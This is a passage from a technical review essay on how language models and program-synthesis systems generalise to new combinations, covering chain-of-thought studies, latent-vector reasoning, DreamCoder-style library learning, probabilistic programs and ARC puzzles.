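Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that reasoning in steps helps because of how training data are organised. A text usually deals with a few closely related things. For example, Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France typically doesn't mention the capital's climate. A model trained on these pages is given examples that link France to Paris and Paris to its climate, but none that link France directly to the climate of its capital.

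A chain of three variables shows how the middle one helps. Suppose snow (A) often closes a mountain road (B), and a closed road often closes the village school (C). A learner has records of the snow and the road, and other records of the road and the school, but none that include both snow and school. The records give

P(road closed | snow) = 0.8 and P(road closed | no snow) = 0.1

P(school closed | road closed) = 0.9 and P(school closed | road open) = 0.2

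If snow affects the school only through the road, the learner can estimate the missing relation by summing over the two states of the road:

P(C | A) = sum over B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

P(school closed | snow) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

P(school closed | no snow) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

If it snows on one day in ten, the school is closed on about 32% of all days. A learner that has to answer without first thinking of the road can do little better than say 32% whatever the weather. Prystawski and colleagues' transformers made roughly this mistake when they answered directly about pairs of variables that had never appeared together, with their answers drifting towards the overall frequency. The paper also proves, for a simplified learner trained only on neighbouring variables in a chain, that going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering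 directly.

Prystawski and colleagues generated ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and about as many links between them. Each training sample listed the values of a small cluster of linked variables, in lines such as "X42=1". In each world, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in a sample. In the test, the transformer received the value of one variable from such a pair and had to estimate the probability of the other, either immediately or after generating values for other variables that it selected.

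The transformer's estimates were significantly more accurate when it generated other variables first. The variables it chose worked about as well as the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables did not help. A transformer that saw all the variables together, including the 25 pairs, and answered directly had to train more than three times as long to reach the same accuracy as one that combined local data with written steps.

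This supports part of Bengio's argument, that the knowledge people put into words comes in small factors. The sum over B is correct only if the joint distribution splits into one factor for snow and road and another for road and school. If the head teacher also closed the school because of snow when the road was open, a learner couldn't detect this from the records of the two pairs, and 0.76 would be too low. Small factors let a learner pick up knowledge in pieces and join them later.

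Training on small groups of variables isn't enough. In a control experiment where the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the transformer did not learn relations that it could chain together. The success of chain of thought in models trained on ordinary text is therefore some evidence that people tend to mention together the things that affect each other. If sentences were short only because talking takes effort, we would have less reason to expect this. But Prystawski and colleagues built their worlds with few links between variables, so their experiments show what follows if the real world is sparse without measuring how sparse it is. The reasoning steps consisted of arbitrary labels like "X42", which suggests that chain of thought depends on named intermediate results rather than on English.

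### Splitting a problem into smaller ones

In 2022, written steps raised a language model's score on SCAN's length split from 17% to almost 100%. The method, least-to-most prompting, comes from Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model first splits a command into a series of shorter ones. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", these are

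1. look right
2. look around right
3. look around right thrice
4. walk twice

The model then translates the commands in order, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. To translate "look around right thrice", it only has to repeat the answer to "look around right" three times. The prompts contained eight examples of splitting and 14 of translating, and the model had no further training.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to CFQ and COGS, where the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence. In CFQ, "art director" can stand for a relation to a particular film in one question and for a person's occupation in another. The model therefore first works out the sentence's grammar, then translates a series of simpler but complete sentences. The method also selects worked examples that resemble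 parts of each new sentence.

The table compares three ways of prompting the same OpenAI model, Codex. Standard prompts contain only questions and answers.

| Task | Standard | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 16.7% | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| CFQ, sample of 500 questions | 80.8% | 87.2% | 94.4% |

On SCAN, chain-of-thought prompting used the same 14 translation examples and explanations as least-to-most prompting, but did no better than a standard prompt. Written steps helped only when each step slightly extended something the model had already solved.

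On the full CFQ test with the greatest divergence, Drozdov and colleagues' method averaged 95.0%, against 90.9% for the best earlier network, which was designed for such tasks. It drew its examples from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training set. On COGS, with a simplified notation for the formulas, it scored 99.2%, or about 170 errors in 21,000 sentences. Even if all the errors were in the 3,000 sentences that test new structures, the model got about 94% of those right. The first networks tested on COGS had scored close to zero on those sentences, although by 2022 specialised methods had already reached 97.7% and 99.5% on the whole test. For nested clauses, the method used the same prompt repeatedly to find the outermost clause, so twelve levels of nesting took twelve rounds.

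Memorisation can't explain the result, even though the SCAN answers were on the web before Codex existed, because the same model scored only 16.7% with a standard prompt. A better objection is that Zhou and colleagues supplied much of the solution. They chose examples that cover everything the words of SCAN can mean, and showed the model how to take a command apart. The model also wrote repetitions in Python notation, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a separate program expanded them. The results therefore show that a model can apply a known decomposition to much longer problems, but not that it can discover one.

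### When written steps fail

A model may also fail to follow a new sequence of steps even when it has practised each step. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The researchers trained the models on three of the four possible two-step sequences, with the steps written out, and tested them on the fourth.

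The models answered correctly 100% of the time on sequences from training but only 0.01% of the time on the missing one, where their written reasoning steps were correct and only the final answers were wrong. In another test, the models practised the two operations in one order only and then had to apply them in the reverse order. Their written steps were wrong, but every final answer was right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

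Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They back this up with a theorem, which in simplified form reads

test error ≤ training error + 2B × distance + a term for the sample size

Here B is the largest possible error, and the distance between the training and test distributions ranges from 0 to 1. For a combination that never occurs in training, the distance is 1, so the theorem's upper bound on the error is at least 2B. Every model satisfies this bound because no error can exceed B, so the argument depends on the experiments.

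The experiments show a failure of systematicity, since the models had practised both operations in both positions. But training on only three of the four sequences puts very little pressure on a network to learn a general procedure. Redhardt and colleagues found good recombination with 16 modules and many more combinations. Zhao and colleagues' models also learned the missing sequence quickly when it made up just 0.015% of additional training data, which suggests that they had already learned most of what it required. Llama 3 and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters showed similar weaknesses after training on the same kind of data, so small size alone doesn't explain the result.

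Balesni and colleagues' models, by contrast, successfully used written steps to combine facts they had never combined before. The results may differ because Balesni and colleagues changed the people in their test but kept the procedure, which was always to find the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace, while Zhao and colleagues changed the procedure. On this evidence, written steps carry over more easily to new content than to new sequences of operations. Least-to-most prompting is consistent with this, because its examples supply the procedure.

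Errors also accumulate over long chains. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and the model never recovers, a solution with n steps is correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that probability is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and 5% for three hundred.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found a similar pattern in multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. After training on solutions with every step written out, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed completely on larger ones. Most of the wrong values in its working came from correct operations on earlier wrong values. The models also showed signs of memorisation. When they multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at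 least one error.

Dziri and colleagues also prove a limit for tasks that repeat one operation many times. Let c be the greatest probability that a model with a wrong intermediate result returns to the right one in the next step. As the number of steps grows, the limit on accuracy approaches

c / (c + ε)

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the limit is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a model that doesn't notice its mistake can recover only by luck. But a model that checks its work can have a much larger c, and at c = 0.2 the limit is 95%. Zhao and colleagues note that long chains of thought in newer models include reflection and error correction. The proof therefore shows only that long reasoning needs either very reliable steps or effective checking, not that it must fail. The GPT-3 scores predate these methods, so they don't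 indicate how well the leading models of 2026 perform.

### Reasoning in vectors

If silent reasoning fails because an intermediate result is in the wrong form or the wrong layer, one remedy is to feed the network's internal state back in as input without turning it into a word. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a model, called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A language model normally converts its last internal vector into a word and reads that word as its next input, but Coconut reads the vector directly. Its training begins with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with vectors.

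Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2. In one task, ProsQA, the model receives statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and must find a path from an individual to the right category, past many dead ends. Another task, GSM8k, consists of school mathematics problems.

| Version | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Writes out steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
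| Coconut's gradual training, with a fixed "pause" symbol instead of vectors | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 76.1% | 14.4% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to a vector's ability to keep several paths open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. In one example, the model first gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category that led nowhere. One vector later, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. But replacing the vectors with a meaningless pause symbol worked almost as well on ProsQA, so most of that gain seems to come from the gradual training. The vectors made a clearer difference in mathematics, but written steps were still better there.

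The last row is evidence against any claim that Coconut reasons independently of language. Without written solutions to learn from, Coconut did no better than a model that answered directly. CODI, a 2025 successor, also depends on written solutions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as learning to match the internal states of a model that writes out its steps.

It isn't clear that models that reason in vectors do so step by step. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on chained arithmetic problems and found intermediate results in its vectors when there were two or three steps, but no visible chain when there were four or more. But on two-step questions about facts, the method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) was about as accurate as chain of thought and faster. A survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), reports that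 reasoning in vectors also works with images, which could make it useful for knowledge that is hard to put into words.

The best evidence for recombination without words comes from Cheng and Zhang's *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026). They trained five versions of the same network from scratch on an extended form of ProsQA. One answered directly, one wrote out its steps, one used pause symbols, and two reasoned in vectors without ever seeing written reasoning. The first three did well on paths of the lengths they had practised but poorly on longer ones, because they relied largely on local features of the graph. The two that reasoned in vectors handled longer paths better. Their internal activity looked like a search that spreads outward from the starting point one link at a time, which a network can continue for as many steps as it needs. On this task, then, a network learned a reusable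 procedure from answers alone, and that procedure worked better than the one learned from written steps.

ProsQA, however, puts all the facts in the prompt, which Balesni and colleagues found makes silent combination easier. *DiscoLoop* (2026) sets a harder test, with two groups of entities that share the same relations. The network trains on two-step questions about one group but only on single facts about the other, and then has to answer two-step questions about the second group. The paper proposes a network that feeds back both its internal state and the vector for a word. If Balesni and colleagues are right about why silent reasoning fails, the word's vector should help, because it gives the intermediate result in the form that the network normally takes as input.

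## How formal languages with semantics support recombination

Written steps help a model partly because each one gives the next a definite starting point. But a step in English can be ambiguous, and the model has to learn from examples how the meanings of words combine. The designer of a programming language or a logic avoids both problems by defining a grammar for how the parts fit together and a semantics that gives every combination a meaning. A calculator can therefore add 37 and 58 without having been given that sum before.

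### A language with four primitives

A small language for taking lists of numbers apart has four primitives, the words that its designer defines directly: input, reverse, rest and first. Its grammar allows two types of expression, lists (L) and numbers (N):

L → input, reverse(L) or rest(L)

N → first(L)

Write m(e, s) for the meaning of the expression e when the input is the list s. Four rules define it:

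- m(input, s) = s
- m(reverse(e), s) = m(e, s) in the opposite order
- m(rest(e), s) = m(e, s) without its first item
- m(first(e), s) = the first item of m(e, s)

For an empty list, "rest" gives the empty list again and "first" gives 0, so every expression has a value for every input.

Suppose nobody has ever written first(rest(reverse(input))). Its value for s = (4, 7, 2, 9) follows from the inside out:

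m(reverse(input), s) = (9, 2, 7, 4)

m(rest(reverse(input)), s) = (2, 7, 4)

m(first(rest(reverse(input))), s) = 2

The new expression picks out the second-to-last item. It works even if nobody has put "reverse" inside "rest" before, because the rule for "rest" applies to any list. Systematicity therefore holds by construction, and so does productivity, since an expression with 40 nested functions needs the same four rules as one with two. The networks trained on SCAN had to learn such rules from examples, and often learned something else.

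The rules don't guarantee that the primitives suit the task. These four primitives move and remove items regardless of their values, so no expression in the language, however long, can find the largest number in a list.

Formal languages with semantics also don't guarantee that a learner finds the right expression. If the goal is to pick the second-to-last item and the only example turns (4, 7, 2, 9) into 2, then first(rest(rest(input))), which picks the third item, fits as well as the correct expression. Both expressions use four words, so choosing the shorter one doesn't settle the matter. A second example with the input (4, 7, 2, 9, 5) would distinguish them, because its second-to-last item is 9 and its third is 2.

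### The search problem

Even when a language can express the solution, finding it may take too long. With 50 primitives, there are 50¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁷ strings of length ten. A computer that tried a million a second would need about 3,100 years to try them all. Types help because they exclude most strings before the computer runs anything. If only ten of the 50 primitives fit at each point, 10¹⁰ strings remain, and trying them takes less than three hours. But searching the strings of length 15 would take about 32 years, even with types.

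A better vocabulary makes the solution shorter. If ten additional functions cut it from ten words to five, there are 60⁵ ≈ 780 million strings to try, which takes 13 minutes even without types. Functions that don't shorten the solution make the search longer, since going from 50 functions to 100 multiplies the number of ten-word strings by about a thousand. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes designing a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of problem, as painstaking because a missing function can make a task unsolvable and superfluous ones can make the search intractable.

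### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that builds its own DSL. The system starts with some general-purpose functions and typically 100 to 200 tasks, each given as a few input-output examples or as a picture to draw. It then repeats three phases.

**Search.** For each task, the system tries programs in the order that a neural network considers most likely to succeed. It scores those that work by

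P(program | task) ∝ P(task | program) × P(program | library)

For most tasks, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it doesn't. The second multiplies together one probability for each function in the program, so it favours short programs.

**Compression.** The system searches its solutions for recurring pieces and adds the best of them to the library as new functions, aiming to minimise the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions. In the list language, for example, reverse(rest(reverse(x))) removes the last item. Defining this as a function "drop_last" takes three words and saves two each time a program uses it, so the combined length is shorter from the second use.

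Recurring pieces are often hidden, because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. DreamCoder therefore also considers other ways of writing each program. In one case, one program doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number. A compact data structure let DreamCoder represent about 10¹⁴ possible rewrites of them within minutes. The shared piece was "map", which applies any given function to every item in a list.

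To train the network, the system writes random programs with the current library, runs them to create new problems, and searches for the simplest solutions. The network learns to predict the solution from the problem. Half of its training problems are invented and half are real ones the system has already solved, because the real ones alone would be too few.

Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. New library functions reduce depth but increase breadth somewhat, and the network reduces breadth. If the network narrowed the 60 functions in the earlier example to ten likely ones at each step, there would be at most 100,000 five-word programs to try, which would take a tenth of a second.

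DreamCoder's sorting program shows how much this can save. The system first learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the maximum, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest number. With these functions, sorting a list took five calls, and DreamCoder found the program in under ten minutes. Written with the original functions, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

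On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the winner's 82.4%. It did so with a single library that it had learned, even though the competition supplied a hand-made library for each problem. It solved nearly all the test tasks in drawing and in building block towers, while none of the alternatives, including versions without compression or without the network, solved more than 60%. Given data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned 93% of them after building vector operations such as the inner product.

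The test tasks came from the same families as the training tasks. Such a test would reveal little about recombination in an ordinary network. Here the language already ensures that new combinations have the right meaning, so the test measures whether the system can find them. The results show that it can when its library suits the problems, but not how well it would do on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

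DreamCoder typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors to learn one domain. In the most ambitious experiment, it started from little more than the primitives of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and rediscovered the standard functions for working with lists while solving 20 introductory programming tasks. This took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues also chose problems with crisp symbolic solutions, and they acknowledge that most real-world data are far messier.

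### Descriptions as a guide to abstractions

Compression favours functions that shorten the solutions found so far, and these aren't always the ones that help later. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, give the example of a system that has drawn polygons with sides of length 3. A function with that length built in may compress the solutions better than one that accepts any length, although a programmer would prefer the general one. Descriptions such as "large six gon" and "small nine gon" point to the general function, because they name size and shape separately.

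Their method, LAPS, adds such descriptions to DreamCoder. It estimates how likely each word is to be paired with each function, and favours libraries in which functions correspond closely to words. It also trains the search network on the descriptions. LAPS treats a new word as probably referring to a function that earlier solutions seldom used, much as children tend to assume that an unfamiliar word names an unfamiliar thing.

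With descriptions, the average share of tasks solved rose from 43% to 82% for drawing, from 74% to 96% for questions about scenes, and from 33% to 55% for text editing. The library itself had improved. In a test without descriptions or neural guidance, plain search solved 62% of the drawing tasks with the best LAPS library and 41% with DreamCoder's best.

Most of these descriptions came from templates, which always use the same word for the same thing. When LAPS learned from human-written descriptions, its best score on drawing was 59%, not far above the 50% that DreamCoder reached in its best run without language. The best run with templates reached 98%. Training on templates and testing on human-written descriptions gave 89%, so irregular wording seems to be a problem mainly while the system is learning its functions.

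LILO, a system by Grand and colleagues, uses a large language model trained on text and code to propose programs from each task's description, alongside an ordinary search. A fast compression algorithm extracts new functions from these programs, and a language model then gives each function a name and a short explanation.

For example, a text-editing program that needs the concept of a vowel has to list five letters, and there are 26⁵ (about 12 million) ways to fill five places with letters. The language model has learned which letters are vowels, so it can write the list directly. Compression turns the list into a function called "fn_42", and the naming step renames it "vowel_regex". A later program can then define a consonant as any letter that is not a vowel.

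When the language model had to use functions with names like "fn_42", its average score on text editing fell from 76% to 53%. Descriptive names raised it to 63%. Renaming a function doesn't change its formal meaning, so the names can only have helped the model choose the right function.

The full system scored 77% on text editing, almost the same as the language model with ordinary search and no library. On drawing it scored 49% against 38%, but its results varied so much over three runs that the difference may be due to chance. There is better evidence for the libraries in a test where Grand and colleagues froze them and ran a plain search without any language:

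| Library | Text editing | Drawing | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting functions only | 22.0% | 0.9% | 29.1% |
| DreamCoder with descriptions | 41.6% | 30.6% | 91.6% |
| Extracted afterwards from the programs of the language model with search | 55.7% | 27.6% | 89.0% |
| LILO | 64.3% | 41.1% | 92.6% |

Searching with the language model also took less time than ordinary search. Grand and colleagues estimate that one round of the language model's proposals cost as much money as 48 processor-hours of DreamCoder's search. The full system uses both kinds of search, so running it incurs both costs.

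These experiments support Bengio's idea that words point to useful abstractions. They also suggest that natural language helps a system choose which functions to have, and that the formal language ensures those functions work together in new programs.

### Sentences as probabilistic programs

Programs that edit lists give definite answers, but most everyday reasoning involves uncertainty. A probabilistic program represents uncertainty by making random choices, so each run produces one possible world. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose that understanding a sentence means translating it into code that constrains such a program.

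Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament. The program gives each player a strength drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. It also gives each player a laziness between 0 and 1, which is the chance of pulling at half strength in a match. A team's strength is the sum of its players' efforts, and the stronger team wins.

The language model Codex receives this program and a few sample translations, and then translates new sentences. "Josh won against Lio" becomes

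(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))

and the question "Would Gabe beat Josh?" becomes

(query (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))

To answer the question, the system runs the program many times, discards every run in which Josh doesn't beat Lio, and counts how often Gabe beats Josh in the rest.

In a simplified version, each player is strong or weak with equal probability, a strong player always beats a weak one, and a coin decides matches between equals. Of 800 simulated worlds, Josh beats Lio in 400, and he is strong in 300 of those. Gabe beats a strong Josh a quarter of the time (75 worlds) and a weak Josh three quarters of the time (another 75). Gabe's chance of beating Josh is therefore 150/400 = 37.5%, compared with 50% without knowing that Josh beat Lio. In the full example, Josh also beats Alex and then Lio and Alex together, and Gabe's chance is 23.9%.

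The friend telling the story then adds that Gabe has beaten Josh in a huge upset. The win is strong evidence that Gabe is strong if Josh is rarely lazy, but weak evidence if Josh is often lazy. The program reaches both conclusions without a rule about upsets or lazy champions, by combining separate pieces of knowledge about strength, effort and winning. Each piece involves only a few variables, as in Bengio's sparse factor graphs.

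The semantics applies only after a sentence has been translated into code, and the translation can go wrong. "Very strong" has no exact meaning in English. One of Wong and colleagues' sample translations defines it as a strength above 75, which covers about 11% of players. For "pretty strong", Codex used a threshold of 60, which covers about 31%. Both thresholds are sensible, but others would give different answers. A translation can also leave something out. "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" suggests that the two cooperated well, but the code records only that they lost.

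A fixed program can't use information about anything it has no variable for, such as an injury or the weather. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write a new program for each situation. The language model first translates the observations and questions into code with placeholders, then describes the relevant background knowledge and how the variables depend on one another, and finally writes the program that defines them. At each stage it generates several candidates and keeps the one it rates best.

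They compared the results with people's judgments about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, including stories to which other participants had added details. The programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model did when it answered directly or with a chain of thought. This is evidence that the method resembles human reasoning, but it doesn't show that the judgments are correct. The method also depends on the language model to identify what is relevant, and inference within a program can't make up for a missing variable.

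### Primitives learned from observation

All these systems start with primitives that people wrote. The Neural Theorizer, which Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, learns its own. It sees only pairs of observations, such as an image before and after some unknown sequence of edits. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the first observation into an internal state.
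2. A second network compares this state with the target and picks a symbol from a small codebook.
3. A third network, which the whole system shares, applies the symbol to the state.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until the result matches the target.

The sequence of symbols is the program. The symbols have no meaning at first and acquire it through how the shared network learns to use them.

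Baek and colleagues tested whether a program inferred from one pair also worked for a different starting point. This test matters because a system can reproduce a target by storing the answer. One comparison network described each change with a single list of numbers. It reproduced 43% of the targets for unseen combinations of moves on a grid, but its descriptions never worked for another starting point.

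The table gives the Neural Theorizer's scores when training included a third of the possible combinations of up to three operations. The operations move an object up, down, left or right in the grid task, and multiply a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7 in the arithmetic task. The longer programs have up to eight moves or six multiplications.

| Task | Unseen combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 93.3% | 84.5% |
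| Grid, with search | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Arithmetic | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| Arithmetic, with search | 75.9% | 52.4% |

The comparison networks scored below 1% throughout. Some primitives never appeared alone in training, so the Neural Theorizer must have extracted them from longer sequences.

The arithmetic scores show that search remains a problem even with four primitives. Getting from 73 to 273,750 takes four multiplications by 5, one by 3 and one by 2, and only 30 of the 4,096 possible sequences of six operations work. The system usually failed when it followed its first choice at each step. It did much better when it sampled 1,024 programs and kept the one with the most support, which suggests that it had learned the operations and lacked only a way to find the right sequence.

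During training, Baek and colleagues required every intermediate state to correspond to a possible observation. Without this requirement, all the scores on the grid fell to zero. Written reasoning steps may help for a similar reason.

The preference for short programs needed careful tuning. With a larger codebook, a strong penalty on length reduced the score on longer grid programs from 93% to 17%, because the system learned symbols for whole sequences of moves. With a setting that favoured longer programs, the system still scored 75%.

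The learned language offers weaker guarantees than the list language. A neural network carries out each step, so a symbol's meaning is only approximately the same in every state, and errors can build up in long programs. Baek and colleagues used small artificial tasks and describe the work as a proof of concept. They note that the learned primitives needn't match human concepts or real causes.

### The case for exact meanings

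In English, "the reversed list without its first item" could mean two things. For (4, 7, 2, 9), reversing the list and then dropping the 9 gives (2, 7, 4), while dropping the original first item, 4, and then reversing gives (9, 2, 7). In the list language, these are written rest(reverse(input)) and reverse(rest(input)). Each expression has only one meaning, so a learner can reuse part of a program without ambiguity about what that part does.

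Types rule out some mistakes before a program runs. The grammar rejects reverse(first(input)) because "first" returns a number and "reverse" takes a list. Goyal and Bengio wanted attention in neural networks to have similar types.

A computer can also check programs mechanically, which lets a system benefit from an unreliable source of ideas. LILO checks the grammar and types of each program its language model proposes, then runs the program on the examples, so a wrong guess usually wastes only time. By contrast, a model may carry an error in written reasoning steps through to its answer. Some facts about programs can even be proved in general. For example, reverse(reverse(x)) equals x for every list x, including lists longer than any tested.

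However, checking a program shows only that it meets the specification, which may not fully capture the intended task. Suppose the task is to return the second-to-last item of a list, and the only example is (4, 7, 2, 9), with the answer 2. A program that returns the third item passes, and so does a look-up table containing only that example. Exact semantics lets a system verify that a program fits the examples, but the system still needs an inductive bias to choose among the programs that fit.

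### Concepts that resist exact definition

Many concepts have no definition that anyone can write down. In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, Jang points out that the best formal definition of "an image of a cat" is a neural network trained on many images that people have labelled. If even "cat" has to be learned from data, he argues, richer concepts probably do too. He would therefore leave language to language models, which can handle vague and ambiguous words as people do.

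Model-theoretic semantics, the standard approach in formal linguistics, assigns each expression an object in an abstract structure. In the earlier example, "red" meant the set {2, 4}. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how different minds come to share concepts, object that this leaves out the real world. The theory shows how the truth of "the tiger eats the boy" depends on the meanings of "tiger", "eats" and "boy", but it takes those meanings as given. Likewise, the red-grass example doesn't explain how anyone could look at a patch of grass and tell that it belongs in {2, 4}.

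This objection affects any language about cats or grass, but not the list language, because lists are already inside the computer and "reverse" can operate on them directly. Probabilistic programs partly answer the objection, since their words refer to variables in a model that predicts what people will observe. But in the tug-of-war example, Wong and colleagues had to decide that there was such a thing as strength and how it affected matches.

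A formal language can also have learned classifiers among its primitives. One of Jang's examples, "pick up the leftmost object that is not a cup", shows how this might work. "Cup" is vague, but "leftmost" and "not" have exact definitions, and they determine how the parts combine. Suppose a classifier assigns three objects, from left to right, probabilities of 0.97, 0.40 and 0.02 of being cups. If its errors are independent, the probability that the middle object is the target is 0.97 × 0.60 ≈ 0.58. For the object on the right it is 0.97 × 0.40 × 0.98 ≈ 0.38, and for the one on the left it is 0.03. The program can act on the most probable object or request clarification, and it works the same way with "shoe" in place of "cup".

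This answers the objection that formal languages can't express vague concepts, but it brings back the problem the language was supposed to solve. A classifier for "grass" that has seen only green lawns may have learned to rely on the colour. Shown red grass, it might give a probability of 0.05, while the classifier for "red" gives 0.98. The expression red(x) and grass(x) is well formed, and multiplying the two probabilities is a reasonable rule, but the result is about 0.05 for something that is red grass. Exact rules for combining concepts give the right answer only if each concept keeps its meaning in new combinations, and for learned concepts that depends on training.

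The formal structure does make such a failure easier to repair. An engineer can test the two classifiers separately, find that "grass" is the one failing, and retrain it on grass in unusual colours. This improves every program that uses the word, including programs about purple grass or horses eating grass. In an undivided network, it is harder to find which part has failed, and a correction for red grass may not carry over to anything else.

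## Natural and formal languages compared on the same tasks

Researchers have given similar puzzles, proofs and planning problems to systems that work in English and to systems that work in formal languages. In most of these comparisons, the underlying model, the number of attempts or the amount of human help also differs.

### An ARC puzzle

Many of the comparisons use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The example below is a smaller version of an illustrative puzzle in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026). B is blue, R is red, Y is yellow and a dot is an empty cell.

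```
before        after
. . . . .     . . . . .
. B B B .     . B B B .
. B . B .     . B Y B .
. B B B .     . B B B .
. . . . R     . . . . R
```

The new grid is

```
B B B B .
B . . B .
B B B B .
. . . . .
```

The intended rule is "colour the inside of the blue outline yellow", which fills both enclosed cells in the new grid. The rule "colour a cell yellow if it has blue on all four sides" also fits the example, but it leaves the new grid unchanged because the two enclosed cells are next to each other. A program for the intended rule could mark every cell reachable from the edge of the grid without crossing blue, then colour the unmarked empty cells yellow. The English rule is shorter because its reader already knows what "inside" means.

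Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that real puzzles have grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, usually with about three examples. The solver gets two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and counting. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so solving one means combining these notions in a new way.

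People find these puzzles fairly easy. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, contains only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

### How people explain the puzzles to each other

Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, turned 400 ARC puzzles into a two-player game. One player saw the examples and wrote instructions. The other saw only the instructions and a new grid, and tried to draw the answer. For 354 of the puzzles (88%), at least one description worked, so English can express most of the rules. But players who followed a description drew the right answer only about half the time. The writers could also consult earlier descriptions of the same puzzle.

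Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from the successful descriptions. Phrases that told the reader what to look for and phrases that gave a way to check the result were each about as common as commands. Writers also often repeated an instruction in different words. For the puzzle above, someone might write: "You'll see a blue outline. Colour everything inside it yellow. There should be no empty cells left inside." A reader who had coloured only the cells with blue on all four sides would see from the last sentence that they had missed some.

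A DSL has no way to express such advice, but it also has less need of it, because its commands aren't ambiguous.

English also has a far larger vocabulary. The successful descriptions used 642 different words, while Acquaviva and colleagues built a DSL with 103 primitives and still couldn't guarantee that it covered every puzzle. The size of the DSL made programs harder to find, since there are 103⁵ (about 11.6 billion) ways to choose five primitives in order.

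They then trained a system to find programs in this DSL and tested it on 183 puzzles, each of which at least one person had solved from a description alone. The system solved 18 from the examples and at most one from the descriptions. With both, it solved 16, or 22 after extra training on artificial descriptions. The system predates language models that could write programs well, so its low scores don't indicate what current systems can do. But the gap between its scores with only examples and only descriptions shows how much it relied on the examples to reject wrong programs.

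### Python programs and English instructions

The developer Jeremy Berman has built both natural-language and formal-language systems for ARC. In 2024, he had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, write up to 500 Python functions for each puzzle. His system tested them on the examples and used the best ones as starting points for new functions. The system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, whereas the model scored 14% by itself, according to *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, which runs the competitions.

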